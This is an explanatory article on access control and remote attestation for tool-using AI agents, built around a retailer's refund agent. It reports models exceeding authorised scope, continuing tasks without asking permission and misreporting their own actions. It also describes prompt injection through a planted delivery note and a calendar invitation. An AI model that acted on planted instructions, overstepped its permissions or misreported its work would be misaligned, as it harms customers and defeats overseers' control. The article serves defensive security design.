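# Per-action attribute-based access control and remote attestation for AI agents

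## What are access control and remote attestation, and why do AI agents need them?

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may read a file, change a record or move money, and under what conditions. Remote attestation lets a machine prove to a distant party what software it has loaded. Engineers developed both long before today's AI agents, access control for employees logging in to databases and remote attestation for servers in other people's data centres. They are now adapting them to agents, which are programs in which a language model picks the next step.

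An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. In a conventional program, a developer specifies in advance which operations can run, so whoever grants it a permission knows roughly what the permission will be used for. An agent told to "settle this complaint" works out its own steps while it runs. The person who gave it access has not seen those steps, so even a sensible permission may allow a bad action.

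### The agent, its tools and the parties behind a request

In a hypothetical example, a retailer runs a support agent that handles customer complaints. The agent has three tools: `read_order` fetches an order's record, `issue_refund` pays money back, and `send_email` emails the customer. The retailer lets the agent refund up to €200 on the ticket it has been assigned. The current ticket is about an €80 order.

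The model can reach the payment service only through the program around it, usually called the host. The host gives the model a description of each tool. The model then produces structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as `issue_refund` with an order number and the amount 80. The host turns this text into a real request, sends it, and adds the reply to the model's input, where it can influence the next choice. Each such request, with its arguments, is a tool call.

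*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, defines a tool call as any request through a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, transmit or act on information. Looking up an order therefore needs permission just as paying out money does, although a mistaken lookup usually does less harm. A study cited in the review counted 177,436 tools, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. A growing share of these tools perform actions.

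A refund issued through an AI agent involves four parties. The customer asks for the money. The model chooses to call `issue_refund` and fills in the amount. The host holds the credential, the secret that the payment service accepts. The payment service, which may belong to another company, carries out the request. In an ordinary web shop, a logged-in customer presses a button, and the shop checks that the order belongs to that account. Surapani and colleagues point out that with an agent, planning steps, retrieved documents, the results of earlier calls and arguments written by the model can come between the original request and the final action. By the time the payment service receives "refund €80", the request may contain no record of who wanted it or why.

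The retailer also has a say in what the agent does, and its wishes can differ from the customer's. A customer may ask for €300 when the retailer's rules forbid it. The retailer may also give the agent a tool that this customer has no right to use, such as one that reads other people's orders. A check on the action therefore has to account for both the retailer and the customer.

### Authentication, authorisation and attestation

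Authentication establishes who is making a request. When the host connects to the payment service, it presents its credential, and the service uses it to identify the requester as the retailer's support agent. Authorisation determines whether the action may go ahead for this amount, on this order, at this moment. The rules can attach permissions to roles, as in role-based access control (RBAC), or depend on facts about the requester, the resource, the action and the situation, as in attribute-based access control (ABAC). Attestation concerns which program, and which version of it, is running on the machine that sent the request.

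An agent can hold a valid credential and still lack the authority to issue a particular refund, yet people often treat proof of identity as sufficient. Many credentials in use today do not even prove identity. In *Back to the Future* (2026), a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo note that a static API key, a long string that a program sends with its requests, does not prove who is sending them. Any person or service that obtains the key can make the same requests, and developers often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

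Shared keys appear to be the most common arrangement. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat an agent as having its own identity; the rest lend agents the credentials of human staff. If the retailer's support agent shares a key with its stock-keeping software and two test scripts, the payment service's log will record that a holder of the key requested €80, but not which one. The retailer will then have trouble investigating a wrong refund, let alone preventing it.

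### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

Three ideas from older security work recur in nearly every design for controlling agents.

Least privilege means that a program holds only the permissions its task requires. The support agent needs to read the order on its ticket, refund up to €200 on that ticket and write to that customer. An unrestricted key to the payment service would let it refund any order for any sum, and the only safeguard would be an instruction in its prompt. Fisher and Galluzzo argue that agents make this old problem worse, because an agent pursuing a broad goal may try many routes quickly and reach for tools or data nobody expected it to use. They add that narrow permissions are not enough, since an agent may also find and use a forgotten credential.

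Complete mediation means that the system checks every access when it happens, even if the program passed an earlier check. Suppose the support agent starts work at nine with a valid ticket and a colleague closes the ticket at ten. A system that checks only at the start of the session would still pay out a refund at eleven, while one that checks each call to `issue_refund` would refuse because the ticket is closed.

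A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. For example, a retailer's AI agent may have access to a payment service that customers cannot reach themselves. If a customer persuades the agent to refund a stranger's order to the customer's own account, the payment service receives a request from a trusted party with a valid credential, and the customer has used a power that the retailer never gave them.

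### Prompt injection and the model's own restraint

A shop's checkout page typically has a box for delivery notes. Instead of arguing with the agent, a customer could type an instruction there to refund €200 on some other order. When the agent later calls `read_order`, it gets the note with the rest of the record. The model receives the retailer's instructions, the customer's message and the contents of the order as text, and it can't reliably tell which parts are commands. In this attack, called prompt injection, someone plants text in material that an agent reads, and the model treats it as an instruction.

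Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a way around authorisation, whereas researchers often discuss it as a weakness of language models to be trained away. They describe it as a variant of the confused deputy, in which an agent acts on text from an untrusted source with a legitimate user's authority. They recommend separately tracking who passed authority to whom and where each piece of content came from. The order database is relevant to both, since the agent needs permission to read it and it also supplies text that nobody has vouched for. If the attacker uses the planted note to request €80 on the assigned ticket instead of €200 on a stranger's order, the resulting call is within the retailer's permissions, and the only thing wrong with it is that it originated in untrusted text. A spending limit caps the loss from such a call but does not detect it.

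The retailer needs a boundary that holds whatever the model chooses, because a model's restraint can weaken from one version to the next. OpenAI's recent models illustrate this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the announcement of its flagship model, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its intended scope. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), which relayed the Wall Street Journal's account. The model had continued with tasks without asking the user's permission, and had sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when doing so could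 be unsafe. It had also at times failed to report accurately what it had and had not done, so an agent's own account of its actions is a poor substitute for a log.

In an interview in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the difficulty as a trade-off, because developers want a model that stays within scope but does not give up as soon as it meets friction. Training a model to be more restrained is worthwhile, but the developer balances persistence and caution across all its customers' tasks, while the €200 limit is one retailer's rule. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A retailer that relied only on the model's restraint would have to find out again, with each new release, what limit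 the model kept to in practice.

Asking a person to approve every call, the other obvious substitute, quickly becomes less effective. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which users who face a stream of requests learn to click "allow" to keep the work moving. Attackers already exploit the same habit at login by sending approval prompts until the victim accepts one.

### Hashes, signatures and protected hardware

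The controls described so far apply to the action. Identifying the code that requests an action takes some basic cryptography, and three pieces are enough here.

A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length value that a computer calculates from a file of any size. SHA-256, a widely used method, always produces 256 bits. Changing a single character of the file produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the retailer records the hash of the support program it has reviewed, it can later check whether a copy matches by comparing the copy's hash with the recorded one. This works only if the retailer can trust whoever calculated the copy's hash, because a dishonest operator could run an altered program and send back the hash of the approved one.

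A digital signature deals with part of that problem. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the private key's holder signed it and that nobody has changed it since. The signature doesn't show that the message is true, so a signed statement about what a machine is running is only as trustworthy as the component that made it.

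That component therefore has to be out of reach of the software it reports on. Normally, the administrator of a machine, or an intruder who has taken over its operating system, can inspect and alter any program running there. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the processor shields from the rest of the machine. If the hardware is sound, other software, including the operating system, can neither read nor alter what is inside. A TEE platform can also hash the code it loads and sign the result with a key rooted in the hardware. Remote attestation is based on this signed hash. It gives a retailer that rents servers from a cloud company some evidence about the code loaded on a machine the retailer does not own.

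### Two questions with separate answers

Access control determines whether an action is allowed at the moment it is requested, while remote attestation checks whether the software running is the software we approved. A system that passes one check may still fail the other.

Suppose first that the support program's hash matches the one on the retailer's list, the signature is valid, and the hardware is sound. Although nobody has tampered with the program, the agent can still read the order with the planted delivery note and request a €200 refund on a stranger's order, which the retailer forbids. Otsuka and colleagues describe the same limit in workload identity, a short-lived cryptographic identity that a running program receives after a check on its properties. This identity can show that a trusted process is making the request, but it doesn't guarantee what the process will do next. The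 gap between verifying a program and predicting its behavior is wider with language models than with most software, because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input.

Now suppose the requested action is legitimate, but an intruder has altered the host to copy each customer's name and address to an outside server and changed nothing else. The altered program uses a valid credential to request an €80 refund on the assigned ticket, for a customer whose parcel did go missing. The access rules correctly permit the refund. The copying does not pass through any of the three tools, so checking tool calls would not detect it. Comparing the running program's hash with the approved program's hash would expose the alteration.

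## How does deciding each action on attributes differ from granting a role?

Before the retailer can check a refund, it has to write down which refunds are acceptable. It could list the tools a support agent may use and attach the list to a role, which is role-based access control, or it could write a rule about each refund's order, amount and ticket, which is attribute-based access control. Engineers designed both methods for human employees. People use both terms loosely, so it helps to start with the formal definitions.

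### Permissions attached to roles

Unix user groups and bundles of database privileges already served some of the purposes of roles before *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) proposed a general model of role-based access control (RBAC). RBAC became a US standard in 2004.

Role-based access control has users, roles and permissions. A permission is an approval to perform an operation on an object, such as issuing refunds on orders. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) connects the three with two relations. User assignment, UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES, is a set of user-role pairs. Permission assignment, PA ⊆ PERMISSIONS × ROLES, links permissions to roles in the same way. A user can hold many roles and a role can have many users, but a user obtains permissions only through a role.

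To do any work, the user opens a session and activates some or all of those roles. The permissions available in a session s are the union of what the active roles carry:

`available(s) = ⋃ permissions(r), for every role r active in s`

A cashiers' supervisor can therefore log in as an ordinary cashier without activating the supervisor's powers. Ferraiolo, Sandhu and their co-authors restrict "user" to human beings for simplicity, but mention that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents". In our example, the retailer creates a role called `support_agent`, gives it permission to use the agent's three tools, and assigns the role to the support program.

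### Rules over attributes

Route Fifty (2013), a trade publication for state and local government, traces attribute-based access control (ABAC) to XACML, a policy language published in 2003. Vendors spent the next decade adding ABAC-like features to their products without agreeing on what those features should be, according to NIST (2014), which set out to define ABAC.

The result was a guide by Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*. Under its definition, a system grants or denies a request on the basis of attributes of the subject (whoever is asking), attributes of the object (here called the resource), conditions in the environment, and a policy written in those terms. An attribute is a name with a value, such as `status = open`. The whole method amounts to one function:

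`decide(subject, resource, action, environment) → allow or deny`

*Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (More and Sural, 2025) describes a policy as a set of rules, each of which specifies conditions on the subject, resource and environment, and the operations it covers. In the paper's example of a university library, one rule lets science faculty borrow journals during opening hours, and another lets faculty from any department view a thesis at any time. The system grants a request if at least one rule matches it and otherwise refuses it.

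The amount of a refund doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. The model generates it when writing the call, so it isn't a fact about the agent or quite a fact about the order. The NIST guide's abstract mentions attributes of the requested operation, but its main text says that operations have no attributes, only a fixed set of values such as "read" and "write". This inconsistency hardly matters when an employee opens a file. For an agent, much of the danger lies in the arguments, so the policy needs a way to represent them. XACML allows attributes of the action. A retailer could also treat the proposed refund as the resource, with an order number and an amount as its attributes.

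### One refund, decided both ways

Suppose the model asks to refund €80 on the order it is handling. Under RBAC, the system allows the refund because the program's session has the `support_agent` role active and that role includes `issue_refund`.

Under ABAC, the retailer might write this rule:

```
allow issue_refund if
    order.ticket  = agent.assigned_ticket
and refund.amount ≤ 200
and ticket.status = open
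```

The order belongs to the assigned ticket, €80 is below the limit and the ticket is open, so the answer is again yes.

The role and the rule give different answers when the order, the amount or the ticket's status is wrong. The role permits a refund of €200 on a stranger's order, €300 on the right order, or €80 after a colleague has closed the ticket, while the rule refuses all three. Neither method stops an €80 refund on the assigned ticket that a planted delivery note prompts the model to request.

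The comparison is a little unfair to RBAC, because in practice a programmer would probably write the €200 limit into the refund tool and use the role only to control who can reach the tool. This works, but a manager reviewing the roles won't see the limit, and changing it means changing the program.

RBAC can also express the full rule, with enough work. Each order is an object, so the retailer could create a role for refunding one order, assign the agent to it when the ticket opens and delete it when the ticket closes. Hu, Ferraiolo and their co-authors accept that roles can achieve what ABAC achieves. They object that it becomes difficult and costly to show that so many roles match the original requirement, and that when the requirement changes, someone has to find every role it affects.

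### Counting roles and rules

Security engineers call this buildup of roles "role explosion". Suppose a support agent's permissions depend on four regions, five classes of data, three bands of refund amount and two time windows. If every combination calls for different permissions, the retailer needs 4 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 120 roles.

The number of roles multiplies because an agent with several roles gets all the permissions of each. An agent with one role for German orders and another for payment data can use all German orders and all payment data, even if the retailer meant to allow only the payment data on German orders. To grant only that, the retailer needs a separate role for the combination.

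With ABAC, a few rules over four attributes can cover the same cases as roles. One rule might be enough if it allows a refund whenever the region, data class, amount and time fall within the values recorded for that agent.

Comparing 120 roles with one rule makes ABAC look better than it is. Somebody still has to record four values for every agent, so part of the work has moved from defining roles to maintaining attributes. The rule is short only because the policy is regular. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010) point out in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* that n yes-or-no attributes have 2ⁿ combinations, and that in the worst case ABAC may need as many rules as RBAC needs roles. If the retailer's 120 decisions were unrelated, it would have to write down all 120 under either method.

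The count can also overstate how many roles are needed, since many combinations never occur. If the retailer allows only the smallest refunds at night, the six combinations of amount and time fall to four. If refunds also involve only two of the five data classes, the total becomes 4 × 2 × 4 = 32. If the retailer runs just six kinds of agent, six roles are enough.

Roles can also take parameters. The retailer defines `support(region, limit)` once and fills in Germany and €200 for a particular agent, so it doesn't need a separate role for each region and limit. But the system must then compare the order's region with the region in the role, which is effectively an attribute check.

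Kuhn, Coyne and Weil suggest using roles for attributes that rarely change and rules for those that change often. In their example, a system has ten yes-or-no attributes, four of which rarely change (such as a person's position or office) and six of which change often (such as the time of day). Using only roles or only rules, an organisation might need up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. Combining the two reduces the maximum to 16 roles and 64 rules.

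That reduction depends on whether the two groups can be separated. The rule "no refunds at night" applies to every role. But if supervisors may issue refunds at night and clerks may not, the rule has to mention the role, and the policy has to cover some combinations of role and time again.

### What the check consults and when it happens

Moving from roles to attributes and checking every action are separate changes, and an organisation can make either without the other, though discussions of agent security often treat them as one.

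| | Check once, at login | Check at every action |
|---|---|---|
| **Consult the role** | The program receives `support_agent` at nine and keeps its permissions until it logs out. | The system looks up the program's current role before each refund. |
| **Consult attributes** | The system checks the program's ticket and region at nine, then issues a pass for the day. | The system checks the order, the amount and the ticket's status before each refund. |

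The NIST guide describes role-based access control (RBAC) as evaluating the subject's role when the access request arrives, so RBAC doesn't imply a single check at login. A system that looks up the role each time will refuse refunds as soon as the retailer withdraws the role, but it will let any program that still has the role refund €200 on a stranger's order.

A decision can use attributes and still be made only once. Access control lists, which name the people allowed to use a resource, usually work this way. The resource's owner considers who someone is, what the resource is and what the circumstances are, then adds the person to the list. That person keeps access until the owner remembers to reconsider, so people accumulate access over the years. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil describe a version with roles, in which a module at the front of the system uses attributes such as the time of day to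 choose a user's role, and an ordinary role structure then determines the user's permissions.

The order number and the amount don't exist until the model writes the call, so no check at login can examine them. A retailer that wants to control an agent's arguments must therefore check each action, though those checks can still be based only on roles. The main recommendation of Surapani and colleagues is to authorise each tool call instead of trusting the agent up front. This concerns when to check, so buying an attribute-based product does not by itself put it into practice.

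### Who can do what?

An auditor visiting the retailer will probably want to know which people and programs can issue refunds. RBAC makes this easy to find out, because the auditor only has to list the members of every role that includes `issue_refund`. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil call this feature critical for organisations that need to know how much risk their employees' access creates.

How easily an auditor can see what a role permits depends on the product. Ferraiolo, Sandhu and their co-authors required every RBAC system to list a role's users and a user's roles. They also wanted systems to show which permissions belong to each role, but left that optional because many well-accepted products couldn't do it. Without that feature, an auditor can list the support agents but can't easily see what a support agent may do.

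Roles also simplify routine administration. When an employee changes jobs, an administrator swaps one role for another instead of changing permissions one by one. RBAC is based on the assumption that people change jobs often, while the permissions each job requires change slowly. A fleet of support agents fits that assumption fairly well, because the retailer may start and stop hundreds of copies in a day, but all of them need the same three tools.

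The 2001 proposal also includes a way to divide power. The retailer names a set of roles and a number n, and the system prevents any user from holding n or more roles from the set. If the set has one role for proposing large refunds and one for approving them, and n = 2, no agent can approve its own proposal. A looser form of the rule lets a user hold both roles but not activate them in the same session. The retailer has to define the roles first, and Kuhn, Coyne and Weil warn that working out a good set can take many months.

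Under ABAC, the auditor can't easily tell who can refund the order in our example. The agent assigned to the order's ticket can do so while the ticket is open, so the answer may change during the day, and at times there may be no such agent. To list everyone who can issue the refund, the auditor would have to take the current attributes of every agent and run the rules on them, possibly a large number of rules and in exactly the order the system applies them. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil conclude that this can make it impossible to determine the risk attached to a given job.

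The difficulty arises because whoever writes a rule doesn't need to know who will use it, which the NIST guide presents as one of ABAC's main benefits. A nurse who joins a cardiology department gets access to the heart patients' records as soon as the hospital records her position and department, without anyone editing the rule. Because the rule also covers people its writer has never heard of, it can't list everyone who has access.

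The auditor can still answer some questions by reading the rules. For example, if the only rule for refunds contains `refund.amount ≤ 200`, no agent may refund €300 in a single call. This works for limits written as fixed numbers, but not for limits that depend on changing facts. To find out who used a permission, the retailer has to log the agent's identity with each decision as well as the attributes that justified it.

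NIST describes ABAC as easy to set up but complex to manage. However, More and Sural consider setup harder, and count the work of writing policies among the main obstacles to adoption.

### Relationships and capabilities

Relationship-based access control, one of two other models often proposed for agents, decides a request by following links between people and things. In the refund example, the agent is assigned to a ticket, the ticket concerns an order, and the order belongs to a customer. If the chain is complete, the agent may act. This suits software in which people share work, because the links already exist there for other reasons and change when the work is reassigned. Surapani and colleagues point out that the links can't show whether a series of steps stays within the purpose somebody approved. An agent that reads the order, then emails its contents to the customer's former address,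 has followed valid links throughout. The same criticism applies to an ABAC rule that checks one call at a time.

A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a thing and carries the authority to use it. The retailer might give the agent a capability to refund up to €200 on one order. The agent would have no authority over any other order, so it could not refund a stranger even if it followed a planted note. Capabilities are also easy to narrow. If the support agent hands part of the job to a second agent, it can pass on a version limited to €80. Their weakness is that the issuer can make them too broad. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a capability for a whole email service, which would allow the agent to write to anybody.

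### Does an agent need a hybrid?

Surapani and colleagues conclude that agents need a combination of these models. They would use roles for broad entitlements, attributes for the circumstances of each call, relationships for things like ownership, and capabilities for passing authority on. They also add information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go. They argue that each model alone falls short in a different way.

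This argument rests on the design of the models. The work is a narrative review and reports no trial comparing a hybrid with a carefully written ABAC policy on the same tasks. Although every model has a gap, an agent may not need all of them, because one model may be able to include the others. The NIST guide describes roles and access control lists as, in some ways, special cases of ABAC, with "role" and "identity" as the attributes. In the refund rule above, the link between an agent and its ticket is already an attribute.

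Even a sequence of actions can become an attribute if somebody records it. Suppose the agent refunds €80 three times on the same ticket. Each call passes the rule, yet the retailer has paid out €240. The retailer can prevent this by storing the ticket's running total and requiring that the total plus the new amount stay within €200. The NIST guide fairly claims that ABAC policies are limited only by the rule language and the available attributes, but making attributes available can take a lot of work.

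The argument for keeping roles is that RBAC is simple to administer. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil found that a design that treats a role as just one more attribute quickly loses this simplicity as more attributes are added. They seem to prefer an arrangement in which the role sets the maximum permissions and attribute rules can only reduce them. If P is the set of permissions that the active roles carry and R is the set that the rules allow at that moment, the user gets the intersection, P ∩ R.

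For the retailer, `support_agent` would be the only role that includes `issue_refund`, and the rule about tickets, amounts and status would limit that permission at each call. Without running any rules, an auditor could then list every program that might ever issue a refund, and the system would still refuse a refund on a closed ticket. This is a good reason to combine roles with attributes, and it also applies to systems without AI.

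The other parts of the hybrid are harder to justify for every agent. Capabilities are most useful where agents hand work to other agents. A retailer with one agent and three tools gets less from them, and each extra mechanism is one more place for a mistake. Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open challenge to combine the models without making the policies opaque or the delays intolerable. They also cite Tallam's argument that authorisation across a whole workflow cannot be reduced to checks at each endpoint, whether those use roles, attributes or relationships. If he is right, the parts of the hybrid that follow authority and data from step to step matter most.

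### Authority tied to a task

A different proposal for agents is to authorise tasks instead of people, an idea that dates from the early 1990s. Employees keep their roles for months, but an agent may exist only to settle one complaint, so its authority could begin and end with that complaint.

Surapani and colleagues describe an "authorization envelope", a record of the operations, objects, recipients and time window that a task permits, and of how far the agent may delegate the task. For the current complaint, the envelope might allow the agent to read one order, refund up to €200 on it and email one customer. More familiar permissions, such as a general permission to read files, don't specify why the agent needs the files or when the job is over. An expiry time only partly makes up for this, because the credential may expire before the complaint is settled or remain valid for hours afterwards.

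A call may be valid as the first step of a task and invalid as the fiftieth. A support agent that reads an order once is doing its job, but if it reads the same order fifty times, the retailer might reasonably want to find out why.

At the moment of decision, this is all still ABAC. The task's identifier, its status, the permitted operations and the number of calls so far are all attributes, and the same function turns them into "allow" or "deny". The refund rule above is already task-based in this sense, since the ticket stands for the task.

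The task-based approach adds rules for creating and withdrawing authority. The agent starts with no permissions, receives those one task requires, and loses them when the task ends, even if its role and credential are still valid. An ABAC policy can enforce this but doesn't have to, so a retailer could also write attribute rules that give its agents permanent access to every open ticket.

The envelope of permissions for a task is hard to define. A support ticket has a clear beginning and end and an order number, but an instruction like "Settle this complaint" doesn't specify whether the agent may offer a replacement, or look at the customer's earlier orders to see whether parcels often go missing. Surapani and colleagues describe a system called PAuth that derives narrow permissions from instructions in ordinary language. They note that such instructions can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated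 prompt may lead to a request for broader permission than the user intended. If the model requesting the refund also defines the task, an attacker who can mislead it about the refund can also mislead it about the task.

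## What happens when an agent's tool call is checked?

A rule takes effect only when a component applies it, after the model writes `issue_refund` and before the payment service pays. Most systems divide this work among four components: an enforcement point, a decision point, an information point and an administration point. These names come from XACML and the NIST guide by Hu and colleagues.

### From proposal to log entry

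The customer's parcel has gone missing, and the model proposes to refund the €80. So far the proposal is only text. The host parses it and passes the call to the enforcement point, which intercepts tool calls, holds them for a decision, and then lets them through or blocks them.

The enforcement point first checks and standardizes the arguments. Surapani and colleagues recommend giving every argument a type, bounds and one standard form before execution. For example, a refund limit of 200 also allows −80, or 200 in a currency the retailer never considered. The enforcement point should reject anything that isn't a positive sum in euros before applying the rules.

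It then assembles a request. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body, published a common format for such requests in January 2026. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, define a request as a subject, an action, a resource and an optional context. For the refund, it might read:

```
subject:   type = agent          id = support-agent-17
action:    name = issue_refund   amount = 80 EUR
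resource:  type = order          id = 4471
context:   time = 10:42
```

The format lets an action have its own properties, so the amount, which fitted awkwardly into the NIST guide's scheme, can simply be one of them.

The enforcement point sends the request to the decision point, which evaluates the policy. The request doesn't include the order's ticket or the ticket's status, so the decision point gets them from an information point, in this case the retailer's ticket database. Some decision points store no data, so the enforcement point has to look up the attributes and send them all. Either way, the facts should come from the retailer's records and not from text the model wrote. The retailer's staff write, test and publish the policy's rules at an administration point.

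If the decision is "allow", the enforcement point attaches the credential and sends the payment service exactly the call it checked. If the decision is "deny", it discards the call. In both cases it writes a log entry. According to Surapani and colleagues, the entry should include the instruction behind the call, the arguments (with sensitive fields removed), the chain of people and agents who passed on the authority, the rule that matched and the outcome. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also calls for logging actions that do not go ahead, which is sensible because a run of refusals may be the first sign of an attack.

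An intruder will want to edit the log. To make this harder, each entry can include a hash of the previous one, so that removing an entry breaks the chain. Somebody who controls the whole log can still recalculate the hashes, unless the retailer keeps a recent one elsewhere. Many organisations have the more basic problem that they can't trace all their agents' actions to a human sponsor. Only 28% could do so across all their systems in an industry survey that Surapani and colleagues cite.

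*Before the Tool Call* (2026) condenses the procedure into one function:

`authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)`

The check is a function that takes the tool call T, a "passport" P with the agent's identity and limits, and the policy Π, and returns a decision D and a signed log entry L. The same inputs must always give the same decision, so the function can't consult a language model. If the passport has expired or the policy is unavailable, the decision must be "deny". This is the safe choice, but an agent can't issue refunds while the policy server is down.

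### Four rules and three refunds

The retailer's earlier rule refused every refund above €200. The retailer now decides that a person may approve larger ones. It also forbids refunds on orders with a chargeback, where the customer's bank is already taking the money back. The policy for `issue_refund` becomes:

```
small_refund:   allow   if order.ticket = agent.assigned_ticket
                        and ticket.status = open
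                        and refund.amount ≤ 200

large_refund:   review  if order.ticket = agent.assigned_ticket
                        and ticket.status = open
                        and refund.amount > 200

wrong_ticket:   deny    if order.ticket ≠ agent.assigned_ticket

chargeback:     deny    if order.chargeback = true

if no rule matches:     deny
if several rules match: deny beats review, review beats allow
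```

Suppose the ticket is open and no order has a chargeback. In the third case below, the customer says the missing parcel spoiled a family party and wants €350 in compensation, and the model agrees.

| Proposed refund | Matching rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| €80 on the assigned ticket | `small_refund` | Allow |
| €80 on another ticket | `wrong_ticket` | Deny |
| €350 on the assigned ticket | `large_refund` | Ask a person |

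The last two lines of the policy are known as default deny and deny-overrides. The `wrong_ticket` rule protects against later additions to the policy. For now, the default would refuse a refund on a stranger's order even without it, because no other rule would match. If a colleague later added a rule that lets agents refund any order under €100 during a product recall, `wrong_ticket` would still block a refund on a stranger's order under deny-overrides. Similarly, if the customer's own order has a chargeback, the €80 refund matches both `small_refund` and `chargeback`, and the answer is "deny".

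Default deny blocks calls that the policy's author didn't anticipate, such as calls to a new tool. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' calls from a separate machine, refuses any tool its policy doesn't name. Developers can also switch this protection off. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) turns a written policy for a clinical agent into machine-readable rules, but the base file includes a rule that permits every action on every resource, so only explicit prohibitions restrict the agent.

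Some systems rank their policies, so a prohibition doesn't always override a permission. *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for agents, denies certain operations before it checks the ordinary rules, so a broad permission can't allow them. *aiAuthZ* lets a policy for one user override the policy for the whole workspace. This makes exceptions easy to add, but a careless one can undo a general prohibition.

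### XACML, Cedar and Rego

The retailer could write these rules in any of three common policy languages. XACML, the oldest, is based on XML and is very wordy. Policy writers can choose among several ways to resolve conflicting rules, such as deny-overrides. They can also attach obligations to a decision, such as "allow, and notify the finance team".

Cedar, which Amazon developed, has only `permit` and `forbid` rules. Default deny is built in, and a `forbid` always beats a `permit`. The rule about the wrong ticket would look like this:

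```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { resource.ticket != principal.assigned_ticket };
```

Amazon kept the Cedar language small so that software can analyse a policy and show, for example, that no combination of rules permits a €300 refund. But Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so the retailer would have to rewrite `large_refund` as a `permit` that requires a supervisor's approval as an attribute.

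Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent project, is closer to a general query language. A Rego policy can return any structured value, such as "review" with a supervisor's name. Policy writers have to define the default decision and how to handle conflicts themselves, which leaves more room for mistakes.

The languages also differ when a fact is missing. Suppose the chargeback database fails to respond, so `order.chargeback` has no value. Cedar skips any rule that causes an error, so it ignores the prohibition and `small_refund` still allows the payment. A straightforward Rego version has the same problem, because a condition on a missing value doesn't match. XACML has a separate result for errors, "indeterminate", which the enforcement point can treat as a refusal. In Cedar or Rego, the retailer can add the condition `order.chargeback = false` to the rules that allow refunds, so that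 they don't match when the value is missing.

Some instructions can't be expressed in any of these languages. The clinical policy in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* has 56 points in eight sections. The Cedar version keeps only the points that a rule can check using recorded data. Four sections have no Cedar file because checking them would require a classifier to interpret the agent's text.

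### When a person has to decide

Many agent systems have a third outcome besides "allow" and "deny". *Agentao* calls it "prompt", and *Before the Tool Call* calls it "escalate". The OpenID format has only true and false, so the decision point would return "false" for the €350 request, along with a field stating that a supervisor must approve it. Gazitt and colleagues give a similar example of a refusal that includes instructions for a stronger login. Once the supervisor approves, the enforcement point sends a second request with the approval attached.

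*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a grant, which delegates part of a user's authority to an agent, from an approval, which confirms a sensitive operation or enlarges the grant. The supervisor's approval enlarges the agent's grant from €200 to €350 for one refund, so the approval should be valid only if the supervisor is authorized to refund €350 herself.

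The approval must also apply to one exact call. Otherwise the model could get approval to send €350 to the customer's card and then change the destination. In SUDP, a system that Zhou and Zhang describe, the user approves a standardised description of the operation, and a separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches. There is no settled practice yet, and *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), still listed the link between an agent's identity and that of the approving human as an open question.

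Surapani and colleagues would show the supervisor the operation, its arguments, the material that influenced the request and the authority the agent already has, rather than just a box reading "Allow this action?". She could approve the action once, reduce the amount or refuse. They would save these prompts for decisions that matter, to limit consent fatigue.

A language model can do the review instead of a person. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses a separate model to review steps that the original policy didn't foresee, such as searching a drive for a file the user asked the agent to attach. If that model approves the step, it grants a limited permission, and a rule-based monitor checks the call again. This saves people's time, but the outcome depends on another model's judgement.

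### Where to put the enforcement point

Surapani and colleagues compare six places for the enforcement point, from beside the model to inside the service that carries out the action. For a refund, the differences are roughly these:

| Placement | What it can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The tool's name and arguments | A program can call the tool by another route |
| In the agent's runtime | The task, earlier steps and work passed to other agents | It works with only one agent framework |
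| In a wrapper around each tool | The exact order and amount | It misses side effects inside the tool |
| At a gateway or tool server | The order, the operation and the details in the token | It may not know the task or which text prompted the call |
| At the operating system or sandbox | Files, processes and network connections | It can't tell a proper refund from an improper one |
| Inside the payment service | The order and the requested operation | It often knows only who holds the credential |

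A check near the resource is harder to avoid than one near the model, but it has less information about the task and why the agent is making the request.

Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with a calendar assistant. A user asks it to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a planted request to email the user's salary information to an outside address. The assistant then tries to send the email.

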